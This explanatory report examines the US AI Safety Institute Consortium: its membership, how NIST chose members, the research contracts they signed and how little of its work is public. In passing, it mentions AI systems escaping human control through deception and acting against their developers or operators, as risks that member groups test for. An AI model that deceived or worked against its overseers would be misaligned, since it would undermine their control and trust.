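# The US AI Safety Institute Consortium: its members, their influence and what became of it

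## What the consortium was for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formed the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) in early 2024 from companies, universities, civil society organizations and research groups. Its members were to help a new government body, the AI Safety Institute, work out how to test advanced AI models and what to advise the people who build them. The consortium began with more than 200 members and grew to about 280. Since May 2026 it has been called the NIST AI Consortium.

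NIST is a "nonregulatory agency" of the Department of Commerce, according to Reuters' *US to launch working group on generative AI, address its risks* (2023). It develops measurement methods and writes technical guidelines. NIST describes its mission as promoting American innovation and "industrial competitiveness" through measurement science, standards and technology. Its main document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a general method for finding and handling the risks of an AI system. NIST (2023) offered the framework as a voluntary resource.

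Voluntary guidance can still influence companies through their customers. At a July 2024 event, transcribed in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2024), the host Gregory Allen gave the example of a bank whose chief technology officer reads a NIST guideline and asks Google or Microsoft to show that they follow it before the bank buys anything. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, agreed that she expected the guidance to work this way. AI companies therefore had a stake in the wording, and Crouse (2024) noted at the launch, in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, that the companies the guidelines would affect might also get to contribute to them.

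### The executive order and the institute

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed the order that set all this going. In section 4.1 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), he gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to:

- write a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content);
- write a companion to NIST's existing guide to secure software development, for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models";
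- start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, especially where they could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- set guidelines for red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm;
- help make testing environments available, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

NIST also had to produce guidance on authenticating content and on watermarking, which means embedding a hard-to-remove signal in AI output so that people can identify the output later.

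Biden's order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), works across many kinds of task, and performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. NIST therefore had reason to write about weapons and loss of control even if no group concerned with those dangers had joined the consortium. The presence of these risks in later NIST guidance is, on its own, weak evidence that any member put them there.

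Two days after the signing, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to support the department's work under the order, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. That day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the audience at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England that she would "almost certainly be calling on" the academics and industry people among them (Sandle and Shepardson, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, 2023). Kelly, who had worked on the order at the White House, became director the following February. She divided the institute's work into testing models before release, writing guidance, and doing research.

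NIST could hardly have done this alone. ETCentric's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Debuts with 200 Members* cites VentureBeat's report that the agency had about 3,400 staff, an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion and a reputation for being short of money. Those resources had to cover far more than AI. Private companies owned the most capable models, and much of the science did not exist yet. Kelly said in 2024 that even some developers could not explain why their models produced certain outputs, and that laboratories, research institutions and nonprofits were each publishing their own standards and best practices.

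Another reason she gave was that the institute wanted "broad community adoption" of its guidance. The consortium's members would advise NIST on that guidance and were also among the organizations that would have to adopt it.

### A new measurement science

NIST set out the consortium's purpose in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice published on 2 November 2023 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice's central phrase is "a new measurement science". Members were to help identify reliable techniques and metrics that work on large systems and that different organizations can use together. NIST singled out the most advanced AI systems, "such as the most capable foundation models", for particular attention.

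NIST's earlier consortia give some idea of what a measurement science for AI would consist of. *A USAISI Workshop*, NIST's slides for a workshop on 17 November 2023, points to Genome in a Bottle, a consortium that characterizes a few human genomes so thoroughly that they can serve as benchmarks. A laboratory that sequences one of them can compare its result with the agreed one. AI evaluators had little of that kind to work with. Allen told Kelly that one government might demand a safety score of ten and another accept a five, but that the scores mean nothing unless both governments measure safety in the same way.

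The notice lists nine tasks for the consortium. Most follow the order closely, covering benchmarks for harmful capabilities, secure development, testing environments, red-teaming and authentication of digital content. Others are broader, covering the skills of AI workers, how people make sense of AI in different settings, and how the organizations involved in an AI system depend on one another over its lifetime. AI safety was one of 17 fields of expertise that NIST listed for members to bring, alongside others such as fairness, psychometrics and economic analysis. The special attention to the most capable models was therefore one part of a very broad programme, and an organization could join without any interest in catastrophic risks.

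Besides expertise, NIST expected members to contribute models, data or products, infrastructure for shared projects, and space for visiting researchers and workshops. It wanted the consortium to host discussions, conduct joint research, and try out test systems and prototypes.

The consortium's purpose had barely changed when Raimondo announced it on 8 February 2024. NIST placed it under the institute and tied it to the order's priorities: guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking. NIST also called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet established, but the announcement gives no count of teams.

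The early documents differ slightly on how open the consortium would be. NIST promised in the notice that its work would be "open and transparent", and an official repeated the promise in remarks to the November workshop, which NIST (2023) published. The workshop slides added the qualifier "where possible". The qualified wording proved more accurate, as NIST had still not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

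### The institute, the consortium and the public working groups

Three bodies with similar names worked on the same assignments, and press coverage did not always keep them apart.

The AI Safety Institute consisted of government staff. They ran its tests and issued its guidance under the government's name.

The consortium consisted of outside organizations that each signed the same research contract with NIST. Participants kept working for their own employers. Private individuals could not join, and still cannot. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, only legal entities can be members, and each must name in its contract every person who takes part.

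NIST's public working groups were much looser. In June 2023, months before the order, NIST invited volunteers to join a Public Working Group on Generative AI by filling in a web form. They met in an online workspace and could help write NIST's profile for generative AI, a guide to applying the Risk Management Framework to that technology. The consortium also had its own working groups, five in 2024, which only consortium members could join.

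The overlap makes it hard to trace who influenced what. NIST planned to use the public group's work for its assignments on testing and red-teaming, and to combine that work with written answers to a request for information in a draft for public comment. Those answers were due on 2 February 2024, six days before Raimondo announced the consortium. A sentence in a finished guideline could have come from a civil servant, a volunteer, a consortium member or a member of the public who wrote in, and a reader usually cannot tell which.

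### Four ways to have a say

An outside organization can influence a body like this by choosing its topics, drafting its text, getting access to models and data, or blocking a result. It can have one of these powers without having the others.

Biden had chosen most of the topics in the order, and NIST added more in the notice, but the emphasis was still open. At the November workshop, NIST's staff proposed four working groups: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. The consortium ended up with five, according to a February 2024 list by the law firm Husch Blackwell. Red-teaming and safety and security each got their own group, while society and technology lost its group. The firm wrote that NIST created the five groups based on the workshop, so the attendees may well have changed the agenda. It is not known which of them argued for the change.

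Drafting gives more influence, because whoever writes the first version settles much of what follows. In its notice, NIST made the consortium "responsible" for developing guidelines, which suggests that members would write them. In July 2024, Kelly described a more modest role, in which the institute developed the evaluations and issued the guidance, and members helped to improve both. Oddly, the volunteers in the public working group were more explicitly invited to write than the organizations under contract were.

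Companies that developed models had an advantage over other members because they controlled access to them. A research group that wants to know whether a model would help someone make a pathogen needs to test the model, sometimes in a version without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. NIST expected members to contribute models, but its notice gave no member a right to examine another member's models. NIST also warned that it might not use everything members offered. Evaluators without models of their own had to ask developers for access, and developers could decide how much to share.

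In the notice, NIST offered members neither a vote nor a veto, so no outside organization could formally block a guideline. In practice the large developers probably come close, since a voluntary guideline has little effect if they all refuse to follow it. A small safety nonprofit has no comparable threat to make, because NIST can still publish if it walks out.

### Why the balance between members matters

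Some members of the consortium sell the products that NIST's guidance covers. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, described the agency's job in November 2023 as "helping industry understand how to manage the risks inherent in AI products". Amazon was open about its own interest when it said, in a statement NIST published at the launch, that it hoped to help inform international standards "in the interest of our customers" and of the communities where it operates.

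This creates a conflict of interest, though there is nothing sinister in it. A developer gains from guidance that its models already satisfy and from tests that cost little to run. Customers will push it to fix faults that hurt them, but will push much less on dangers that fall mainly on other people. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have used it. Among the members, the catastrophic-risk organizations had the clearest reason to raise such dangers. These are nonprofits and research groups whose stated main purpose is to reduce the risk of mass harm from advanced AI or from biology. One was Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and welcomed the consortium in a statement.

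Kelly answered that industry "has a real incentive to get this right", because a serious accident could hold back the whole technology. She had a point, and there is also a practical argument for involving developers, since their engineers know things about their models that nobody else does and won't use guidance they find unworkable. But the incentive she described is strongest for accidents that people can trace to a company's product, and weaker for a rare disaster that has many contributing causes or that a competitor's model might have caused just as easily.

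The catastrophic-risk organizations had a slant too. When NIST's staff work on pathogens, they have less time for fraud and discrimination, which Biden also named in the order and which other civil society members had good reason to want prioritized. Counting seats is not enough to judge whether the consortium was fairly balanced. Fifty companies that only receive newsletters would have less influence than one nonprofit that writes the first draft of a testing guideline. But even a nonprofit that attended every meeting would learn little about a model that its developer refused to share.

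Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, the Department of Commerce announced the institute on 1 November, and NIST invited organizations to join the consortium on 2 November. Raimondo announced the consortium, with more than 200 members, on 8 February 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 May 2026 NIST gave the consortium its present name and a wider scope, with work due to resume in August. By November the agency was writing the center's name as "CAISSI", as in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

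## How members were chosen and who they were

Organizations applied to join the consortium by sending NIST a letter of interest. NIST invited the letters in its notice of 2 November 2023, and in a press release on the call NIST said that it wanted collaborators "from across society". Applicants could write by web form, email or post. Apart from an address and a contact person, they had to tell NIST:

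- which role or roles they would play in the consortium;
- what expertise they would bring;
- which products, services, data or other technical capabilities they would use in its work.

NIST did not ask who funded an applicant, whose interests it represented, or whether it sold products that the guidance would cover. It also told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters, because it would not treat anything they sent as proprietary. The letters should therefore contain few secrets, but NIST does not seem to have published them.

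The notice set no deadline, and NIST said it would accept letters "on an ongoing basis" until it announced that it had finished selecting participants. It later set a deadline of 15 January 2024, which gave organizations 75 days to respond. NIST received more than 600 letters, and Raimondo announced the first members 24 days after the deadline.

Applicants whose letters NIST accepted had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a US federal laboratory works with an outside organization. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported an annual fee of $1,000. Some organizations cannot legally sign a CRADA, and NIST could admit them under a different agreement.

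NIST marked five organizations as provisional on its list of the first members: the AFL-CIO Technology Institute (part of the main US trade union federation), the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. It did not define the term there, but it had probably accepted these organizations before they had finalized the contract. The list also seems incomplete. A research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign became a provisional member on 8 February, according to Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, but the university is not on the list.

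NIST stopped taking new letters after the deadline. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), updated as late as June 2025, states that organizations that had already applied were still eligible. Others had to wait for NIST to reopen applications, which it expected to do in 2025 but did only in May 2026.

### First come, first served

NIST promised in the notice to select applicants with complete letters "on a first come, first served basis". It is hard to see how that rule could lead to admitting just a third of them, because it excludes people only when places are limited, and NIST did not announce a limit.

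Part of the answer is that the one-third figure counts only applicants who had joined by the launch. Twenty-four days is a short time for a bank or a university to get legal approval for a government contract. NIST said in February 2024 that it would keep admitting organizations that had applied before the deadline, and by December the consortium had more than 290 members without having reopened applications. If all the new members came from the original applicants, nearly half of those applicants eventually joined.

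That still leaves roughly 300 that did not. Some will have sent incomplete letters, and others may have disliked the contract or lost interest. But NIST also expected to turn some away, since it told applicants in the FAQs that they would hear when it had "selected or declined" them. It also planned to start work once it had enough letters "to address all the necessary components and capabilities", and taking whoever wrote first would not guarantee that. Most likely NIST accepted complete and relevant letters roughly in the order they arrived and used its judgement in borderline cases.

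NIST did not explain its choices in the notice, on the consortium's web page or in the FAQs. It gave no scoring criteria and no reasons for declining anyone. It also did not say when each letter arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether early applicants got in ahead of late ones. In mid-December 2023, halfway through the application period, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST to complain about a similar lack of openness over planned research grants connected with the institute, according to VentureBeat, which cited Politico.

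If NIST admitted applicants roughly in the order they applied, companies may have made up a large majority only because more of them applied. NIST reserved no seats for any kind of organization and promised no balance between them. Admitting applicants in order tends to favour organizations with staff who read the Federal Register, meaning large companies, universities and Washington non-profits. But showing that NIST itself favoured industry would require knowing which applicants it turned down.

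NIST kept the first-come rule for its new call in 2026 and now says it also screens every applicant before offering a contract.

### Between 200 and 290 members

NIST's published figures for the size of the consortium don't quite line up.

| Date | NIST's figure |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | more than 200 |
| December 2024 | more than 290 |
| March 2026 | 290+ |
| May 2026 | more than 280 |

Membership rose during 2024 because NIST was still working through the letters it had. NIST gave the December figure in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. A few of the additions are known by name. Queen Mary University of London and the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, each announced that they had joined, and neither is on the February list. Quick Heal, an Indian cybersecurity company, is not on that list either, but it has a statement on the page where NIST collected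 comments from members.

The drop from 290 to 280 is harder to explain. NIST (2026) used the higher figure in slides dated 27 March, and NIST used the lower one two months later, when it renamed the consortium. Strictly speaking, the two are compatible, since 290 is more than 280. NIST may have reused an old number in the May announcement, or the membership may have shrunk through mergers, closures or expired contracts. In July 2026 NIST said that it had sent contract amendments to all original members "with active CRADAs", which suggests that some contracts were no longer active. It did not say how many, and the figures are too rough to show that ten organizations left that spring.

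No later complete list seems to be public. Most of the 70 or so organizations that joined after the launch are therefore unknown, and any analysis of the membership has to rely on the February 2024 list.

### The February 2024 list

The list has 225 entries. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, appears twice, under B and under H, which leaves 224. The University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each have two entries for different institutes, so there are 222 separate institutions.

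NIST did not sort the members into groups. The table below puts each institution in one group only. The catastrophic-risk group is filled first and includes only non-profits and research groups whose stated main purpose is preventing mass harm. Trade associations are grouped with companies if their members are mainly companies. University research centres count as universities, whatever they study. The civil rights row includes groups that speak for consumers, workers, internet users or particular communities. Non-profits that fit none of these descriptions are listed under "other".

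| Group | Institutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 128 | 58% |
| Universities | 36 | 16% |
| Other non-profits, including think tanks, hospitals and professional societies | 35 | 16% |
| Civil rights, consumer and labour groups | 12 | 5% |
| Catastrophic-risk organizations | 8 | 4% |
| Governments | 3 | 1% |

Another person would classify a few members differently. The Data & Society Research Institute, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Free Software Foundation are under "other" here, and moving them to the civil rights row would bring it to 15. Companies and their associations would still be the majority under any reasonable classification.

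The industry majority did not have a single interest in what NIST wrote. Its 128 members were 116 companies and 12 associations. Only about a dozen of the companies were training their own large general-purpose AI models, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Many of the others bought AI or sold services related to it. The list includes seven banks, the four largest accounting firms, the oil company BP, the tractor maker John Deere and Beck's Superior Hybrids, which sells seed to farmers. A bank that buys AI systems wants them rigorously tested, so it may have more in common with an independent evaluator than with the company selling the system.

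The three government members were the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and the technology departments of California and Kansas. The 12 civil rights, consumer and labour groups included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance, UnidosUS and Queer in AI.

### Counting the catastrophic-risk organizations

Eight members meet the strict definition:

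- Apollo Research;
- the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco;
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute;
- FAR AI, which looks for ways to make models fail;
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do on their own and used to be called ARC Evals;
- Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers;
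- SaferAI, a French group that works on risk management;
- SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics.

They made up just under 4% of the institutions on the list. There were almost as many banks.

A wider count adds eight organizations that work on such risks but also do much else, or that are companies. Three are RAND, a large policy research institute, and two think tanks that work on security, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The others are CivAI, which demonstrates AI dangers to the public; Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on those dangers; Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy; the Institute for Progress, which works on science and innovation policy more generally; and the Federation of American Scientists. In the federation's *FAS joins US AI Safety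 Institute Research Consortium* (2024), its chief executive, Dan Correa, said it was "committed to reducing societal risks from powerful emerging technologies". The wider count comes to 16 institutions, or about 7%.

RAND is in the wider count only, because reducing catastrophic risk is not its main purpose. It also studies health care, schools and military logistics. But some of its staff worked on dangerous AI capabilities and biological weapons, and by March 2026 the center that succeeded the AI Safety Institute listed RAND, METR and SecureBio among its partners under separate agreements. If members were ranked by staff time spent on these risks, RAND might well come ahead of some of the eight small groups.

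Anthropic is harder to classify. Its founders set it up out of concern about the dangers of advanced AI, and it has written about catastrophic risk more than most of its competitors. But it trains and sells some of the most capable models, so it has the same conflict of interest as other developers and belongs with the companies.

The same reasoning applies to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. In *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*, the Forum called multi-stakeholder processes "vital for developing safe and trustworthy AI". Its technical interests overlap heavily with METR's, but unlike METR, it answers to developers. Counting both Anthropic and the Forum would bring the total to 18 institutions, or 8%.

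### Who was missing

Crouse called the absence of the Future of Life Institute "an interesting omission". The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Non-members could also send NIST their views. Future of Life Institute's *Response to Request for Information* (2024), dated 21 February, answers NIST's public request for advice on its assignments under the executive order.

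Several other names that a reader might expect are missing from the list too. They include:

- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company;
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups concerned with AI catastrophe;
- the University of California, Berkeley, home of the Center for Human-Compatible AI;
- the American Civil Liberties Union;
- Consumer Reports.

It is not clear whether any of them applied. Some may never have sent a letter, and NIST may have declined others or admitted them later in 2024. An organization's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence of what NIST thought of it.

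Organizations did not have to be American to join. The first members included the British and French safety groups, Cohere from Canada, and Citadel AI, which described itself in its statement as "a startup from Japan".

### What members said they had joined for

NIST published a page of press statements that members wrote for the launch. Almost all of them praise NIST, which limits their usefulness, but they do show what each member chose to emphasize.

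Six of the eight catastrophic-risk organizations contributed a statement, all except Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, called the launch "a great step towards empirical risk-mitigation and analysis" and said she was excited to help advance AI evaluation "as a field and practice". She did not mention any particular danger. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote about measuring safety and keeping the United States in the lead on AI standards. Adam Gleave of FAR AI pointed out that most engineering disciplines have technical standards to help people test what they build, while AI had little such guidance. He offered expertise in adversarial testing and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

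SecureBio and SaferAI were more direct. SecureBio wrote in its single sentence that it wants AI that is "robust to CBRN misuse risks", meaning that people cannot easily use it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Siméon Campos of SaferAI wrote that the most important question in AI governance was whether a given frontier system is "safe enough", and that he hoped to help answer it. None of the six used the words "catastrophe" or "extinction". They may have adapted to NIST's vocabulary, or may simply have joined for the measurement work that the consortium offered.

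Many companies named the part of the work closest to what they sell. Digimarc, which makes digital watermarks, wrote that robust watermarks "are available today". Scale AI, which sells testing services, welcomed the executive order's recognition of evaluation and red-teaming. Adobe mentioned the standard it had helped develop for labelling the origin of digital content. This was not improper, since NIST had asked applicants which products they would bring, but it does mean that some members arrived already committed to a particular technical answer.

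Matt Boulos, head of policy at Imbue, a company that builds AI agents, wrote in early 2024 that systems able to act in the world on a user's behalf need well-defined standards "before they're built". Such systems were still rudimentary at the time. NIST's page has no statement from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The civil rights groups wanted NIST to define safety more broadly. Data & Society asked the consortium to apply a "sociotechnical lens" to everything it produced, from the earliest stages. This means studying the people and institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS hoped that "impacted communities will have a powerful seat at the table". Taraaz, a human rights group, offered skills such as adversarial testing and evaluation in several languages, which evaluators focused on weapons would also value. The two camps could therefore have used many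 of the same methods even if they competed for NIST's attention.

### What a headcount misses

The organizations on the list differed greatly in size and reach. Google and Erika Britt Consulting, a firm named after its founder, each count as one entry. Microsoft had its own entry and a second through GitHub, which it owns. It was also a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, and other companies could likewise take part both directly and through an association.

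Members also differed in how much of the work they took on. The LF AI & Data Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI, reported that people from its generative AI community had joined all five of the consortium's working groups. A non-profit with two or three policy staff could hardly have done the same. NIST has not published attendance records, so there is no way to know how many of the 222 institutions attended regularly.

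Member counts could also understate the safety groups' influence. Very few members had tested a model for its ability to help make a weapon or to act against its operators' wishes, while METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio worked on little besides such tests. When a working group discussed how to design them, the seed company and most of the banks would have had little to contribute. The eight safety groups would then have been competing for influence with the dozen or so model developers rather than with 214 organizations. It is unknown whether the discussions went that way.

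An organization did not have to be a member to shape a document, and membership did not guarantee influence. In July 2024 the institute published a draft guideline, NIST AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The AI Alliance, a network that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, is not on the February list but commented on the draft and later claimed that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank also absent from the list, proposed a different structure for the guideline in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*.

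The Software & Information Industry Association, by contrast, was a member. On its behalf, Abbate and Lekas urged the institute to use the consortium's expertise "to develop, red-team, and fine tune the draft" before finishing it. Their request suggests they didn't think the consortium had already played a large part in writing the draft.

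## What members signed

To join the consortium, an organization normally had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. Congress created CRADAs in 1986, mainly so that federal laboratories could do research with outside partners and help turn the results into products. The rules, in 15 U.S.C. 3710a, deal mostly with patents, licences and trade secrets. That makes the CRADA a slightly odd fit for a group whose main job was to help write voluntary guidelines.

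NIST uses CRADAs for its consortia whatever their subject. For example, it cites the same section of law in its contract for a consortium on measuring dietary supplements. NIST promised the AI consortium's template only to "qualifying applicants" in the November 2023 notice, but later put an evaluation copy on the consortium's web page.

Under a CRADA, a laboratory and an outside partner both put resources into specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. Congress left the choice of partners to the laboratory's director, though the head of the agency can reserve 30 days to reject or change an agreement. The director must give "special consideration" to small businesses and prefer companies that agree to make any resulting products substantially in the United States. If a foreign company or government controls the applicant, the director must also consider whether the foreign country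 lets US organizations sign similar agreements.

Congress gave no such preference to non-profits or to groups representing people a technology might harm. The section addresses only government employees' conflicts of interest, such as when an official negotiates a licence with a former employer. It has no rule against a company helping with guidance that will cover its own products.

### The fee, and who could pay whom

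Clause 3.5 of the consortium's contract set the $1,000 annual fee that VentureBeat reported at the launch, and added an "intellectual contribution". NIST had not mentioned a fee in its notice, so some applicants may have learned of it only after they applied. No member seems to have reported a waiver, but NIST does not appear to have published what it collected, so some members may never have paid.

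If all 290 members had paid the $1,000 annual fee, NIST would have received $290,000 a year, less than 0.02% of its budget. Congress lets laboratories use such money to hire people for the joint work, and the full amount might have covered one or two salaries. NIST could hardly have come to depend on its members' fees, and the fee would not have kept many organizations out.

A different rule about money mattered more to small members. Under a CRADA, the government can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds to non-Federal parties". NIST could lend a non-profit a researcher or a laboratory, but it would have needed a separate arrangement, such as a procurement contract, to pay the non-profit's staff for their time.

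Members therefore had to fund their own participation. A company could treat the cost as a business expense, while a research group had to find a donor or take people off other projects.

### Organizations that could not sign

NIST did not say which members joined under a separate agreement because they could not sign a CRADA, or what terms they received.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a federal agency that NIST (2024) listed among the first members, very likely needed an agreement other than a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The U.S. Code defines a CRADA as an agreement between at least one federal laboratory and at least one non-federal party, so a contract between only NIST and another federal agency would not qualify.

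The situation is less clear for the state technology departments of California and Kansas. Congress expressly allows laboratories to sign CRADAs with state governments and universities, so any obstacle would have come from the states' own rules. For example, state law often prevents public bodies from promising to cover another party's losses. Public universities can face the same problem, though many sign CRADAs routinely.

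Congress also allows CRADAs with "other persons", which seems broad enough to include individuals. If so, NIST could have admitted individuals as members but chose not to. Independent researchers had to find a member organization to work through.

### Inventions, secrets and publicity

In its FAQs, NIST referred members to the contract for the rules on intellectual property. Congress had already settled the main points:

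- If a member's employee invents something without help from government staff, the member can keep ownership. In return, it normally gives the government a free, permanent licence to use the invention.
- If a NIST employee makes or helps make the invention, the member can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. When there are several partners, they have to divide those rights among themselves.
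- If a member holds an exclusive licence to such an invention, the government can make it license others in exceptional cases, such as an unmet health or safety need.

These rights would interest a company that sells watermarking software. They matter much less for a guideline or a testing method, which is useful only if many people adopt it.

The secrecy rules mattered more to the consortium's work. NIST may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information from a CRADA partner. If a developer told NIST that an unreleased model had failed a safety test, this rule would probably cover the result. Congress made no exception for other members, so a safety organization in the same working group had no statutory right to see the result.

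NIST has more choice over information that the joint research produces. It may choose to withhold this information for up to five years, including from Freedom of Information Act requests, if it would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information had a member supplied it. For example, NIST could keep a qualifying result from March 2024 out of public view until March 2029.

Neither rule protects information just because it is dangerous. A biosecurity group might, for example, write questions that test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The group would want to keep the questions secret because they could help an attacker and because developers could train their models on them. But it might struggle to show that the questions were a trade secret or commercial information, which would be easier for a company protecting a product.

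In 2024, members spoke fairly freely about the consortium, in press releases and in their own words. The amended contract of 2026 restricts them to a set statement, according to NIST.

### How an advisory committee would have differed

The US government also has a much more public way to get outside advice. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, committees that advise federal agencies must generally meet in public and keep records that anyone can inspect. There were 1,021 such committees in the 2023 financial year, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). Senators who backed the law worried that private interests could sway federal decisions without public scrutiny.

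The table compares the law on advisory committees, mostly from title 5 of the U.S. Code, with the law on CRADAs.

| | Advisory committee | CRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Open to the public, with advance notice | No duty to open them |
| Minutes | Must record who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded | No duty to keep them |
| Drafts and working papers | Open to public inspection, with exceptions | No duty to publish them |
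| Membership | Fairly balanced between points of view | No balance required |
| Lifespan | Normally two years unless renewed | No limit set |

Attendance lists and minutes would show which members came to the working groups and what they argued for. Under the two-year limit, an advisory committee set up in February 2024 would normally have needed renewal by February 2026, so NIST would have had to decide publicly whether to keep it going.

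Whether the act should have applied to the consortium is debatable. The act generally covers groups that an agency sets up or controls and that include people from outside government. NIST set up the consortium, nearly all its members were from outside government, and Kelly said they would help improve the institute's guidance. Congress has exempted some public-private partnerships by name, including one against health care fraud, but section 3710a contains no such exemption for CRADAs.

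However, the consortium's stated purpose was joint research. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that federal regulations also exempt groups "assembled to provide individual advice or to exchange facts or information", and NIST could argue that each member spoke only for itself. NIST does not seem to have published its legal reasoning, and agencies and courts often decide such questions case by case.

This exemption may have given NIST a reason not to let members vote. If 200 organizations vote on a recommendation, it is hard to argue that they are giving individual advice. Separate comments fit the exemption much better, but they also leave NIST free to choose which to follow.

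Even as an advisory committee, the consortium could have kept some of its work private. Agencies can close sessions that would reveal trade secrets, for example, if they give their reasons in writing. The act also does not cover subcommittees that report to a parent committee rather than directly to an agency. If NIST had organized the working groups that way, most of the detailed discussion could have stayed private. Federal officials, rather than members, would have decided what to do with the committee's advice.

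### Why so little is public

Because NIST chose a CRADA, it seems to have had no duty to hold public meetings or publish minutes. It published little voluntarily, although the secrecy rules would have allowed more. Those rules protect confidential business information, and an agenda or a list of the organizations at a meeting would rarely qualify. NIST could have published both and removed the occasional sensitive item.

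Congress requires every agency to keep a record of the CRADAs it signs, so NIST should know which organizations joined the consortium after February 2024, apart from any that used a different agreement. Section 3710a does not require NIST to publish that record, but an outsider could request it, along with agendas and attendance lists, under the Freedom of Information Act.

NIST's promise of "open and transparent" work stayed in its FAQs until at least June 2025. NIST may have meant only openness among participants, since the same sentence describes the consortium as "a hub for interested parties to work together". On its application page of October 2026, NIST kept the hub description, dropped "open and transparent", and said that members would receive the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes.

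There may have been good reasons to keep some discussions about some models private. Developers are probably more candid about their models' failures when no journalists are present, and details of biological tests can be dangerous. Those reasons are much weaker for a plain annual summary of what each working group did, which NIST could have written without naming any models.

### Two members under the same contract

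Suppose a non-profit with ten employees and a software company with 100,000 both sign. The non-profit tests AI models for biological risks, and the company develops such models.

The company and the non-profit each owe $1,000 a year, which neither will find hard to pay. Staff time costs far more. Sending one person to each of the five working groups for one day a week would take a tenth of the non-profit's working time, compared with 0.001% of the company's, and NIST cannot reimburse the non-profit under the CRADA. The non-profit will probably choose one or two groups and miss the work of the others.

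If the non-profit's staff invent a better testing method on their own, the non-profit can keep ownership, and the government will normally get a free licence to use it. The company has the same right, but it also has patent lawyers and products to put inventions in. The non-profit would probably give its method away.

The non-profit and the company differ most on access to models. The non-profit needs to test the company's models, but the "intellectual contribution" in the contract sounds more like expertise than access to a product. The company could presumably meet that obligation by sending knowledgeable engineers to meetings. The statute gives the non-profit no right to see any secrets those engineers share with NIST.

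The non-profit might still gain more from joining. A large developer can meet government officials whenever it likes, but a group of ten people usually can't. For $1,000 and some staff time, the non-profit gets regular contact with NIST's scientists and with engineers at several AI companies. If it is one of the few members that know how to run biological tests, NIST may come to rely on its advice.

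### How much power members had

Congress does not require a laboratory to give its CRADA partners a vote or a seat on a steering committee. It also lets the laboratory and its partners agree on how to settle disputes and how a partner can leave. NIST mentioned no vote, steering committee or right of appeal in its notice, on the consortium's web page or in its FAQs, though members may have had them.

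NIST kept the final say over membership and guidance. Members could propose and object, but NIST did not have to agree. A large company had no more formal authority over the guidance than a small non-profit.

Members' strongest legal rights were over their own property. They could keep their inventions, and NIST had to protect their trade secrets. These rights helped members in proportion to what they owned, so the developers of the most capable models benefited most.

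## What the working groups did in 2024

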